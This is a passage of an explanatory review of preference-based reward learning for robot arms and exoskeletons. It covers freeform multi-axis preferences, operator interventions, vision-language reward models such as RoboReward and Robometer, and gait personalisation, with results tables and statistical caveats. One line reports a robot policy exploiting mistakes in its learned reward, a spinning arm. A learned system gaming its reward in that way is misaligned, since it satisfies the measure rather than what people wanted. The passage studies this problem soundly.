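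If the arm can already pick up the bag, the labels can be used to teach it how the user wants that done. Tian and colleagues use them only to adjust a pretrained vision network, so that it treats two videos as similar if they match in ways that matter to the user. The reward for a new attempt then depends on how closely its video matches behaviour the user wants. The software uses this reward to rank many more attempts and trains the policy on those rankings. With 20 human rankings, this method aligned policies for picking up the chips, picking up a cup and placing a fork in a bowl, using a fifth as much human preference data as ordinary preference training.

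### Why one overall preference is ambiguous

As a robot improves, comparing its attempts can get harder. Early on, one attempt may succeed while the other fails, but later both may mostly succeed and differ in speed, neatness and care.

In Torne and colleagues' toast example, one attempt uses the spatula but drops the toast, and the other uses the gripper. If annotators choose each attempt half the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives both the same total reward. This matches the annotators' choices, but it doesn't teach the robot that using the spatula is good or that dropping the toast is bad. Only pairs that differ in fewer ways could teach it both lessons, and in a long task most pairs differ in several ways.

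Annotators may also disagree about which fault is worse, or one annotator may change their mind between pairs. The reward model treats these differences in priorities as random errors. More labels would improve the estimate of the average priority but wouldn't show which criterion decided each answer.

If the annotator instead judges hygiene and plating separately, they prefer A for hygiene and B for plating. Both preferences are clear and don't conflict.

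### How Freeform Preference Learning works

Torne and colleagues built Freeform Preference Learning around such separate judgements. Each round has five steps:

1. **Annotators compare two complete attempts.** They watch the videos side by side and choose the better attempt on each criterion, or "axis", such as speed or hygiene. They can write their own axes or use ones defined in advance. The software discards an answer if the annotator says that the attempts are equivalent.
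2. **One reward model learns from all the axes.** It is a pretrained vision-language model, which takes images together with text. It receives camera images from an attempt and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?"
3. **The reward model scores every recorded attempt** on a chosen set of axes.
4. **The policy learns to imitate all these attempts, good and bad.** The software adds the attempt's scores to the policy's instruction, so that the policy learns what behaviour goes with which scores.
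5. **The robot makes new attempts**, and annotators compare those in the next round.

The reward model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each axis separately. Because it takes the axis name as input, it can use its prior language training to connect labels for "speed", "fast" and "efficient". A system with a separate reward model for each name would have to train each one on its own labels.

The software expresses each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. For example, if attempts average 4 for hygiene with a standard deviation of 2, an attempt that scores 7 has a standardised score of 1.5. After training, the operator writes high target scores into the instruction, and the policy produces behaviour associated with such scores.

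The policy starts from π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The robot made between 128 and 400 attempts per task for preference learning. The policy learns by imitating recorded behaviour rather than searching for actions that maximise the reward, which makes the method practical on hardware. It also has less opportunity to exploit mistakes in the reward the way the spinning arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments did. Asking for scores far outside the recorded range could still produce unpredictable movements.

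### What the separate judgements achieved

Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a physical Franka arm. They compared it with filtered imitation, which imitates the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts, and with two policies trained on a single overall preference per video pair. One of these policies used the same number of video pairs as the new method. The other used many more, to match the number of individual judgements as closely as possible. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts per method.

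| Task | Freeform preferences | Filtered imitation | Overall preference, same number of pairs | Overall preference, matched judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 65% | 64% | 77% |
| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 29% | 43% | 19% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **37%** | **33%** | **34%** |

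The toast task best shows the problem with overall preferences. Annotators compared 295 pairs of videos and gave 1,477 judgements on separate axes. For the matched single-preference policy, they gave 1,492 overall judgements, each on a pair of videos. With almost the same number of labels, the policy trained on separate axes succeeded 70% of the time and the single-preference policy 10%.

A judgement on one axis was about 1.85 times as fast to give as an overall answer, so judging a pair on five axes took about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall answer. At these speeds, the 1,492 overall answers would have taken nearly twice as long as the 1,477 single-axis judgements.

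For folding shorts, the numbers of judgements were not fully matched, because the researchers stopped collecting overall comparisons early. They say that the overall comparisons they did collect still took more time than the separate judgements, so the test is fair in terms of annotators' time, although the single-preference policy had fewer labels. The difference between 55% and 30% could also be due to chance, since each policy made only 20 attempts.

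The cube task favours the new method, because that method lets an operator ask for a high score on a particular bowl. The single-preference policy offered no such control, and its placements were close to random. The main result holds without this task, with the new method averaging 73%, filtered imitation 40% and matched overall preferences 39%.

In a simulated task, how the policy used the reward mattered much more than whether the labels were separate. The arm had to put two objects into boxes in the right order without dropping them. It succeeded 84% of the time with freeform preferences and 79% with matched overall preferences, a difference well within the margin of error. A third policy used the freeform reward model but averaged its scores and gave more weight to actions from high-scoring attempts, and it succeeded only 18% of the time.

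Another simulated task showed the value of scoring the axes separately more clearly. The demonstrations included fast and slow placements of a nut on a left peg, but only slow placements on a right peg. The policy with separate scores learned to combine "right peg" with "fast" and took about 253 steps. The policy trained on matched overall preferences took about 392 steps, similar to the demonstrations.

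Freeform Preference Learning still needs many labels, and used between 750 and about 2,400 judgements per task on the physical arm. At the rates in Lyu and colleagues' studies, labelling the 295 pairs for the toast task would take roughly three to six hours, or more if the videos were longer.

### Why the criteria change

In early rounds, annotators judged the folded shorts mainly by whether the robot had made each fold. Once it folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and the alignment of the finished garment.

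This could happen even if the annotators wanted the same thing. If one attempt never reaches the third fold, the annotator can't compare the attempts for wrinkles in that fold. Once both attempts complete the first fold equally well, the annotator marks them as equivalent on that axis and the software discards the answer. The useful labels therefore shift towards whatever the robot still does better in some attempts than in others.

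If annotators had fixed the list of criteria before the first round, they might not have thought to include wrinkles. Because the reward model takes the names of the axes as input, it can learn a new axis in a later round and then score older attempts on it. Torne and colleagues compare this to a curriculum that moves from coarse faults to fine ones.

It is unclear how freely the shorts annotators chose their criteria. The appendix lists shorts as one of three tasks, out of four, with predefined axes, but also describes its annotators as writing their own. The toast task is a clearer test. Its annotators used 41 different names for their criteria, but these fall into only six topics. Plating quality, hygiene and speed each came up about 285 times, or nearly once per pair. Much of the variety was therefore in wording, and the final policy needed only five axes.

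### Peeling with a knife

Lin and colleagues also wanted a robot to learn about quality as well as success in peeling. A good peel is long, thin and even, but these properties are hard to express as a formula. A person first steered the arm through 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes, and a base policy learned to imitate these strokes.

One expert annotator then rated the apple and potato strokes instead of comparing them in pairs. The annotator put the thickness of the peel into one of six categories twice a second, and gave each whole stroke a score from 0 to 9. The researchers converted both ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and combined them:

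$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{thickness}}+(1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{overall}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ on the thickness rating was 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. For example, a slightly thick moment in an otherwise excellent apple stroke gets $0.85\times0.8+0.15\times1=0.83$. If the thickness rating is very poor, the software ignores the overall score, so a high overall score can't make up for gouging the apple.

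A reward model learns to predict these numbers. The researchers then freeze the base policy and train a second network, the residual policy, to add a small correction to each movement. It learns from the differences between the base policy's actions and those in the demonstrations, with more weight on highly rated moments. Freezing the base policy preserves its ability to hold the blade against the skin, and the residual policy can learn from the existing strokes without further practice.

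The researchers tested each version on five apples and five potatoes, counting a peel as successful if it scored above 3.

| Policy | Apples: successes | Apples: average score | Potatoes: successes | Potatoes: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 3 of 5 | 3.8 | 4 of 5 | 5.9 |
| Corrected using thickness only | 2 of 5 | 3.8 | 3 of 5 | 4.0 |
| Corrected using overall score only | 0 of 5 | 1.4 | 3 of 5 | 4.4 |
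| Corrected using both | 5 of 5 | 7.1 | 5 of 5 | 7.3 |

The reported gain of up to 40 percentage points therefore comes from two more successful apple trials, and the gain on potatoes comes from one more. The 95% confidence interval for the apple success rate is 23% to 88% with the base policy and 57% to 100% with both kinds of rating. The rise in the average apple score from 3.8 to 7.1 is better evidence of an improvement, since the score also reflects how good each peel was.

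The annotator may have given many labels even though there were few strokes. Successful cucumber demonstrations took an average of 46 seconds, which would require about 92 thickness ratings each. If the apple strokes took as long, 150 of them would require nearly 14,000 ratings. Some would be quick to give because neighbouring moments often look alike, but the method mainly saves demonstrations and robot practice.

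The reward model ranked more than 90% of pairs of new samples in the same order as the annotator did. But the annotator applied a fixed rubric, so the high accuracy shows that the model learned this rubric, which may be easier to learn than the less consistent judgements of several cooks. Lin and colleagues say that they weren't trying to model differences between users.

### Learning when a person takes over

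An operator who stops a robot from hitting a table is expressing a preference. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such interventions as labels, so the operator doesn't have to answer separate questions.

The operator watches the arm practise and can take over with a hand-held controller. Whenever that happens, the software stores the operator's action $a_p$ as preferred and the action the policy proposed in the same situation, $a_w$, as rejected. For each stored pair, training reduces

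$$\beta(s)\big(\lVert a-a_p\rVert-\lVert a-a_w\rVert\big),$$

where $a$ is the policy's current action. This moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The number $\beta(s)$, which the researchers call a gate, sets how strongly the preference counts in state $s$.

The gate matters because operators aren't always better than the robot. Another network estimates the future reward from each action. If the estimate is 0.8 for the operator's action and 0.3 for the policy's, the gate's target is $1/(1+e^{-0.5})\approx0.62$. If the policy later produces an action with an estimate of 0.9, the target falls to about 0.48. For practice without interventions, training pushes the gate towards zero, so that the software doesn't apply the operator's preferences where they may not fit.

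Unlike the methods for toast and peeling, OHP-RL starts with nearly random movements and a few successful demonstrations. It also uses an ordinary task reward, which is 1 when an image classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested it on three tasks with a Franka arm and compared it with five other methods, three of which appear below. HIL-SERL adds interventions to the experience the robot learns from, SILRI also trains a network to imitate them, and HACO learns from interventions without the task reward.

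| Task | OHP-RL | SILRI | HIL-SERL | HACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Push a ball | 70% | 46% | 36% | 6% |
| Move a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 16% | 4% |

OHP-RL has a clear advantage only when pushing the ball. On the sandbag task, it leads SILRI by only two percentage points, although the paper says that OHP-RL substantially outperforms every other method there too.

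The operator's preferences improved how the arm pressed the bell. The arm was supposed to approach from above, but without preference modelling the policy often moved sideways near the bell, which could tip it over. A reward for pressing the bell is the same for both approaches unless one fails.

But the preferences weren't enough by themselves. When the researchers removed reinforcement learning on the task reward, success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%. OHP-RL therefore uses preferences to guide learning towards a goal that engineers have already specified, rather than to learn the whole reward.

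### What an intervention reveals

A person who takes over from the robot wanted it to do something else, but their own movement may not be ideal either. For example, an operator who pulls the arm away from a laptop may not care about the exact path it takes afterwards. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) therefore treats the correction only as more acceptable than the robot's plan.

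Mo and colleagues tested how much the path matters by changing how operators intervened in their sandbag experiment. Operators normally moved the arm close to the desired path. When they instead only moved it away from danger, the success rate fell from 66% to 30% for SILRI and from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL. This supports treating interventions as comparisons, although both methods still benefited from the operator's exact movement.

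The timing of an intervention is also ambiguous, because the mistake may have begun before the operator reacted. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method that marks the robot's last few actions before each takeover as undesirable. If the method marks too many actions, it will include good ones, and if it marks too few, it will miss the mistake.

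Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, try to avoid late reactions by showing the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement in a headset, so the operator can take over before a mistake. During the takeover, the policy generates a new plan every half second. The software pairs each rejected plan with the movement the arm actually made, so a ten-second correction can provide nearly 20 labels.

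The researchers started from policies trained on demonstrations and collected five episodes of corrections for each condition. Across four tasks, correcting early led to average success rates of 70.3% with one type of policy and 76.9% with a pretrained vision-language-action model, compared with 44.0% and 57.8% for HG-DAgger, a method that imitates people's corrections. Correcting early also made unnecessary recovery movements about ten times rarer, because the training data contained fewer examples of a person undoing a mistake.

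### Whose preferences the robots learned

These experiments show that a physical arm can learn from human judgements of quality as well as success, but they give less evidence about whether it can learn what a particular user wants.

Torne and colleagues don't describe any outside annotators, and according to their contributions note, three of the four authors worked on the real-world experiments, including preference collection. People who designed the tasks probably know which differences matter and how to describe them consistently. A new user might be slower to find useful criteria, or might care about something the cameras don't show. Mo and colleagues don't say who their operators were. They judged the final policies by success rate and speed, without asking anyone whether the arm behaved as they wanted.

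The peeling study used the same scoring scale for training and testing. Under its rubric, a long, thin peel scores 9 and a long, thick one scores 7. A cook who prefers a thicker peel, perhaps to remove blemishes, would be dissatisfied with the robot's peeling even when it got a perfect score.

The handover study by Dennler and colleagues gives more direct evidence about users, because participants taught the arm their own preferences and rated the result. But they were personalising an existing skill, and the software described each movement with only four numbers, so their task was much easier than teaching an arm to fold clothes.

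Freeform Preference Learning could offer users similar personalisation without new labels, since they can change the target scores in the instruction. For example, they could ask a toast-plating robot to work more slowly but more hygienically. The available settings would still come from the original annotators, and a robot asked for high hygiene would follow those annotators' idea of hygiene.

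## Reward models trained on large robot datasets

A company could train a reward model before it sells a robot, so that customers might not have to label anything. Laboratories have recorded about a million robot attempts at everyday tasks, and vision-language models can already describe what happens in a video. If a model could score behaviour from camera images and a sentence such as "put the mug on the shelf", customers would only have to state the task.

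### A vision-language model as the labeller

RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, keeps the usual training loop but gets its preferences from a vision-language model instead of a person. The model receives two camera images from the robot's practice and a description of the goal. It first describes what each image shows, then says which one better achieves the goal or that there is no clear difference. An ordinary reward model then learns from the answers.

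Each question covers only two single moments, so the method needs more answers than PEBBLE does. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) used 20,000 answers for RL-VLM-F and reported a wait of about five seconds for each. At that rate, asking the questions one at a time takes about 28 hours. Christiano and colleagues' contractors answered slightly faster, but a vision-language model can run without breaks and answer many questions in parallel.

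Ghosh and colleagues' own method, ROVED, sends most of the questions to an embedding model, which is much faster. The model turns an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers, which are similar if the image fits the sentence. ROVED uses the similarity between the camera image and the task description as a rough reward, and adds it up over each of two segments to decide which is better. This takes less than 0.009 seconds, but the results are too noisy to use alone. Policies trained only on the embedding model's rewards rarely succeeded.

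ROVED therefore checks each label against the reward model it is training. If the reward model gives a probability of $p$ to the segment that the embedding model chose, the disagreement between them is $-\ln p$. The software compares this number with an upper limit of 6.9 and a lower limit that changes during training. With a lower limit of 2, for example, it would treat three labels like this:

| Reward model's probability for the chosen segment | Disagreement | What ROVED does |
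|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.2 | Keeps the label |
| 5% | 3.0 | May ask the oracle |
| 0.05% | 7.6 | Reverses the label |

The oracle, either a person or a large vision-language model, answers more slowly but more reliably. Its answers also help retrain the embedding model, as does a task that needs no labels, in which the model predicts which action led from one image to the next. When the researchers left this task out, success rose at first and then fell, because the oracle's labels covered the robot's clumsy early behaviour and didn't prepare the embedding model for what came later.

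ROVED matched PEBBLE on most of eight simulated Meta-World tasks with half as many oracle labels, and it needed 80% fewer on the drawer-opening task. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the oracle, ROVED used 10,000 queries to do at least as well as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000, which saves about 14 hours of waiting. This comparison covered only a few tasks because of the cost of the queries. An embedding model trained on one task also helped with a related one, and in the best case Ghosh and colleagues needed 2,500 labels, compared with 25,000 for PEBBLE.

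These papers don't report using any human labellers. A vision-language model can replace them, but it labels the robot's behaviour only against the goal in its prompt. Its labels won't reflect an owner's dislike of fast movements near the table unless somebody writes that preference into the prompt.

### Scoring a whole attempt

These methods still fit a new reward model for every task. A general model that scored any video directly would make this unnecessary. TOPReward (2026) gets such a score from an existing vision-language model without further training. It prompts the model to judge whether the video shows the task completed, and uses the model's log probability of the answer "true" as the reward.

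*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained models specifically for scoring. Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they contain few examples that deserve a low score. The researchers created such examples from the successes, first by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that task, a partial success for putting the pepper on a shelf, and a failure for cleaning the pot. They also kept the instruction and cut the video short. Finally, they added real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites test robot policies and score the attempts.

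The scores run from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for a final state that meets every requirement. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 scored examples. They then compared 22 models on 2,831 examples whose scores a person had checked. On average, the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.67 points, GPT-5 mini by 0.69, GPT-5 by 0.81, and both the smaller RoboReward model and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.85.

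Special training therefore let a fairly small model match much larger ones, but it barely beat the best general-purpose model, and the general-purpose models in this test date from 2025. Every model's accuracy also varied between collections of recordings. The larger RoboReward model was off by 1.39 points on recordings of one two-armed robot, and Gemini 3 Pro's average error ranged from about 0.4 to 1.5 points depending on the collection. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller RoboReward model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

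The researchers also trained a real WidowX arm on two tasks that weren't in the reward models' training data, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. The arm started from a pretrained policy that turns random noise into movements. The learning algorithm, DSRL, left that policy unchanged and learned which noise to feed it. In one condition a person rewarded each successful attempt, and in the others a model scored the attempts.

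| Source of reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so luck could explain the difference between the person and RoboReward on either task. Luck is less likely to explain RoboReward's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model Google built for reasoning about robots, especially on the monkey task.

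RoboReward replaced fairly little labelling in this experiment. The arm practised for 6,000 steps per task in attempts of at most 70 steps, so a person had to label at least 86 attempts per task, each with a yes or no. An arm that starts from a pretrained policy doesn't need thousands of labels to learn what counts as an open drawer.

### How Robometer learns from failures

The frames of a successful video are easy to score because progress rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A failed attempt is harder to score. If a robot arm lifts a mug, drops it and picks it up again, somebody has to decide how much progress each moment represents. Judging that a successful attempt is better than this one is much easier.

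Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, used this to train a reward model on about a million recordings from 21 types of robot, plus some videos of people. Robometer is a version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters, and its training reduces the sum of three losses:

$$L=L_{\text{progress}}+L_{\text{success}}+L_{\text{preference}}$$

- **Progress.** In a successful video of $T$ frames, frame $t$ should score $t/T$, so the second of eight frames should score 0.25. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins, gives each a probability, and averages them to get the score.
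- **Success.** For each frame, the model predicts whether the robot has finished the task.
- **Preference.** The model watches two videos and predicts which one does the task better, with the usual cross-entropy loss.

The reward for a robot in training is the progress score. The comparisons only help train the network that produces it. Robometer looks at both videos together instead of scoring each one separately, as the Bradley–Terry model would. The researchers found that this led to much better rankings.

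They needed no new human comparisons, because software can build pairs with known answers from existing recordings. If the instruction is to put the mug on the shelf, it can pair

1. a video of a robot that shelves the mug with one of a robot that drops it;
2. a video of a robot that shelves the mug with one of a robot that wipes the table, which also gets a progress score of 0;
3. a video of a robot that shelves the mug with the same video partly or wholly in reverse, so that the robot seems to undo its work.

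Removing the reversed videos hurt the rankings most, probably because a robot that learns by trial and error often gets close to its goal and then spoils the result.

The pairs still depend on earlier labels that mark which recordings are failures. In one collection, a vision-language model assigned these labels and made many mistakes. The million items are videos with descriptions, not separate attempts. For one robot, the researchers got 216,911 items from 34,098 long recordings by also counting the shorter steps within them.

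### Benchmark results

Liang and colleagues tested the models on new recordings from three universities. These recordings were not in any model's training data. One measure is how closely the predicted reward rises with time in successful videos, where 1 is perfect. A second, Kendall's tau, measures how well the model ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. It is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

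| Model | Rise in successful videos | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer, trained on all its data | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Without ties, a tau of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. Part of Robometer's lead over RoboReward comes from better training methods, and the rest comes from more data. The table is somewhat unfair to the other models, since Robo-Dopamine normally receives a picture of the goal, and Lee and colleagues designed RoboReward to score complete attempts rather than every frame. On RoboReward's benchmark, a Robometer model trained only on RoboReward's data was off by 0.75 points, which is better than the RoboReward model of the same size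 but worse than the larger RoboReward model.

A version trained only on progress scores had a tau of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, even without recordings of failures, and adding those recordings raised it to 0.64. The progress-only version was poor at recognising failed attempts even though it tracked successful videos closely, at 0.93.

In a related test, RL-VLM-F with GPT-5 mini as the labeller picked the better of two attempts at the same task 55.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Robometer. RL-VLM-F looked only at the final image of each attempt, so it may have missed earlier mistakes. When the two videos showed different tasks and the model had to pick the one that matched the instruction, RL-VLM-F was right 65.1% of the time and Robometer 97.6%. Both methods were therefore better at recognising what a robot was doing than at judging how well it did it.

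### Robometer on physical robots

In the main robot experiment, a Franka arm practised for about 40 minutes per task, again using DSRL and a pretrained policy. The reward model also detected when an attempt had succeeded and should end. A person only had to put the objects back.

| Task | Before practice | RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bowl from a dish rack to the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
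| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so chance could explain the difference between the two models on the bowl task but is unlikely to explain it on the corn task. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the arm had moved the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the arm to repeat the mistake. The researchers didn't test human-given rewards here, so we don't know how close Robometer comes to them.

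Robometer also helped robots learn from existing data, without new practice. A small SO-101 arm, which was not among the robots in Robometer's training data, learned two tasks from a mixture of expert and careless demonstrations. With Robometer's rewards, it succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as with the best alternative for each task. For a two-armed robot, Robometer searched unlabelled recordings for clips that showed a given task. Policies trained on these clips succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on clips from the best competing search method.

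Robometer could also detect failures. On 100 attempts at seven tasks, it scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. On towel folding, Robometer scored only 0.58, the same as a simple check of the policy's uncertainty.

Robometer doesn't use touch or force data. A loose grip or too much force affects its score only once the result is visible on camera, so the score might not reflect an arm pressing too hard on a patient's skin.

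### When the wording changes the reward

If the user only has to state the task, the reward shouldn't depend on how they phrase it. "Put the mug on the shelf" and "place the cup on the shelf" should lead to the same behaviour. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their goals, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases replaced words, some changed the sentence structure, and some switched between describing the action and describing the result.

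Many vision-language models gave substantially different scores when the goal was reworded, in some cases changing the same recording from a failure to a success. Scores changed more as the wording moved further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced the problem. Reward models trained on robot recordings gave much more stable scores.

When two phrasings lead to opposite verdicts on the same recording, at least one verdict is wrong. A user who chose a phrasing that leads to a wrong verdict would train the robot on the wrong reward throughout, and would get no warning because the software normally receives only one phrasing.

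*GridWM-Judge* reports similar problems in simple grid worlds, where verdicts also changed with the order of the evidence and how the software drew the scene. It suggests that the models don't reliably track what each action changes. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that training text reward models to give similar scores to an input and its paraphrase also made them more robust to other kinds of change. The same training might work for robot reward models, since paraphrases are easy to generate.

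The amount of detail in the instruction also affects Robometer's progress score. In one example from Liang and colleagues, in which a robot made coffee, the score stalled or sometimes fell when the instruction was brief, but rose steadily when the instruction listed the steps. Users may therefore need fewer labels but have to write more careful instructions.

### Progress and personal preference

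Robometer is prompted during training to pick which of two videos "makes more progress towards the task", and RoboReward's scale describes the final state. Neither accounts for whether the user would like how the robot got there. An arm that sets a mug down gently and one that bangs it onto the shelf can both earn a 5 on RoboReward's scale, as long as the mug doesn't break.

Robometer's design even removes some information that users care about. Robometer reduces every training video to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality. This is sensible for measuring progress, but it makes slow and fast movements along the same path look nearly identical. The difference matters to an owner who feels uneasy when the arm moves quickly.

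In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with people's rankings of robot attempts from RoboArena. The models were Robo-Dopamine; ReWiND, a smaller model that also learned from reversed videos; and GVL, which prompts a vision-language model, here GPT-5, to estimate progress. For picking up and placing objects, the models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs as people did. Agreement was in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and 52% to 62% for using tools, which is barely better than guessing.

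Most of the models' errors were rewards that were too high. In one recording, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising the reward because the lid was getting closer to the table. Tian and colleagues blame the shortage of real failures in the training data. They didn't test RoboReward or Robometer, which were trained on more failures and might do better.

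Training on more failures could teach a model preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as not knocking over bowls, but it can't resolve disagreements between users. Suppose two owners compare the same pairs of videos and give opposite answers on 20% of them. A model that gives the same answer for both owners will be wrong for one of them on each of those pairs, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%, however much data it was trained on.

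A user can state some preferences in the instruction, for example by asking for the mug on the shelf "without passing over the laptop". This takes one sentence and no labels. But the lid example shows that a reward model can ignore such a condition, and people often can't describe what they want until they see the robot do something else.

### Can a general model adapt from a few labels?

Supporters of general reward models can reply that the user's labels only have to cover that user's own preferences. If the model can already recognize a shelved mug, 20 answers might be enough to teach it how gently this owner wants the mug put down. Earlier results make this plausible. Hejna and Sadigh's meta-learned rewards adapted to new tasks with dozens of human answers, and in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, 20 rankings were enough to adjust a pretrained vision network.

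The closest evidence for the general models comes from Tian and colleagues, who added examples of failures to GVL's prompt without retraining it. Written descriptions of typical failures helped little or not at all. Adding videos of the failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed examples of how the reward should change during a failure, and these improved agreement by about 10%.

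Nobody had to write those rewards by hand. The software ran GVL ten times to score a pair of attempts and kept a set of scores that ranked the pair as a person had. One human preference was therefore enough to produce a detailed example, but it is a weak check, because about half of the ten sets would pass if GVL scored at random. The examples also taught the model what evaluators generally regard as failure rather than what one person prefers.

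Liang and colleagues retrained Robometer on much more data, about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections, and its tau on this new collection rose from 0.44 to about 0.8. Retraining the original Qwen3-VL on the same recordings gave a tau of only about 0.1, so Robometer is clearly a good starting point. A form of retraining that runs on a single graphics processor worked nearly as well as changing the whole network. But no household will supply 11,000 recordings, and the recordings again concerned success and failure.

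An engineer could also leave the general model unchanged and learn only a small correction for each user, as *Residual Reward Models* does with a hand-written reward. The correction would need inputs that the progress score leaves out, such as speed or distance from people. It might also have to offset large errors in the general model's score.

A direct test of whether a general reward model can learn one person's preferences would collect about twenty labels from each of several people who disagree about the same videos. It would then check whether the model, once adapted to a person's labels, predicts that person's further answers better than it did before, and better than a model adapted to someone else. The experiments on ROVED, RoboReward and Robometer didn't include this comparison. They measured success, progress or agreement with a shared ranking, so a model could ignore individual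 preferences without scoring worse.

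## Wearable and commercial robots with many users

Differences between users are hard to ignore in an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer walk. Only the wearer can feel whether a step is comfortable, so other people can't label the exoskeleton's behaviour from video. The wearer also has to try every option by walking with it, including the unpleasant ones, so a badly chosen question causes discomfort as well as wasting time.

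### Learning how someone likes to walk

Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, tested comparisons on Atalante, a Wandercraft exoskeleton for people who can't move their legs. Many researchers tune exoskeletons to reduce the wearer's energy use. Atalante's wearer doesn't need to make any effort, so researchers can't infer the preferred gait from energy use.

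The researchers first prepared a library of stable gaits. Three able-bodied people each did 20 trials with step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. After each trial, the wearer said whether the gait was better than the previous one and could ask for longer or shorter steps. The software also treated such a request as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just tried. Each person then walked with three step lengths that the software had rated high, middling and low, without knowing which was which. All three ranked them as predicted.

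With ten values for each of six settings, there would be a million gaits, too many for the software to reassess after every answer. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, therefore searched along one line at a time:

1. The software draws a line in a random direction through the gait it currently rates best. Along one such line, steps might get longer and slower together.
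2. It estimates how much the wearer would like each gait on the line and each gait they have already tried or suggested. It uses a Gaussian process, as in the mini-golf study.
3. It draws one plausible set of ratings from these estimates and picks the gait with the highest rating. Gaits it is unsure about sometimes win, which keeps the search from settling too early.
4. The wearer tries the gait, compares it with the previous one and can suggest a change.

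Six able-bodied people with no experience of exoskeletons did 30 trials each, then compared the gait that the software predicted was best with four random ones. The session took about an hour, after an hour of setup. The predicted best gait won 20 of the 24 comparisons. It won all four for four of the people, but only one of four for another.

The preferred gaits would have been hard to guess from the wearers' build. The tallest person, at 1.85 m, ended up with 8 cm steps, while someone 1.66 m tall ended up with 18 cm steps. Tucker and colleagues report that measures favouring a dynamic gait, in which the body falls forward into each step, explain the preferences of five of the six people, while the sixth preferred a steadier gait. However, the simplest of these measures predicted only 37.5% of the preferences of one of the five.

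Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, wanted to learn what people thought of the whole range of gaits, which meant trying some that were far from the best. Wearers rated each gait as very bad, bad, neutral or good, and could also compare it with the previous one. To spare them the worst gaits, the software tried a gait only if

$$\hat f+\lambda\hat\sigma>b,$$

where $\hat f$ is the estimated liking for the gait, $\hat\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the estimate and $b$ is the upper limit of "very bad". Suppose $\hat f=0.2$, $\hat\sigma=0.4$ and $b=0.3$. With $\lambda=0.45$, the value the researchers used with people, the left side is 0.38 and the software may try the gait. With $\lambda=-0.45$ it is 0.02, which rules the gait out. A cautious setting avoids some discomfort but can also exclude gaits that the wearer would have liked.

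Three people each tried 30 of 1,750 possible gaits, then ten more to test the predictions. Most predicted ratings were within one category of the wearer's own. This is a lenient test, because a program that always predicted "neutral" would be within one category of every rating except "very bad". All three people disliked gaits with very little pelvic tilt, but they disagreed about step length and duration.

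None of these wearers had paralysis. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences. Li and colleagues say that firm conclusions require tests with this group.

### Letting wearers adjust the settings themselves

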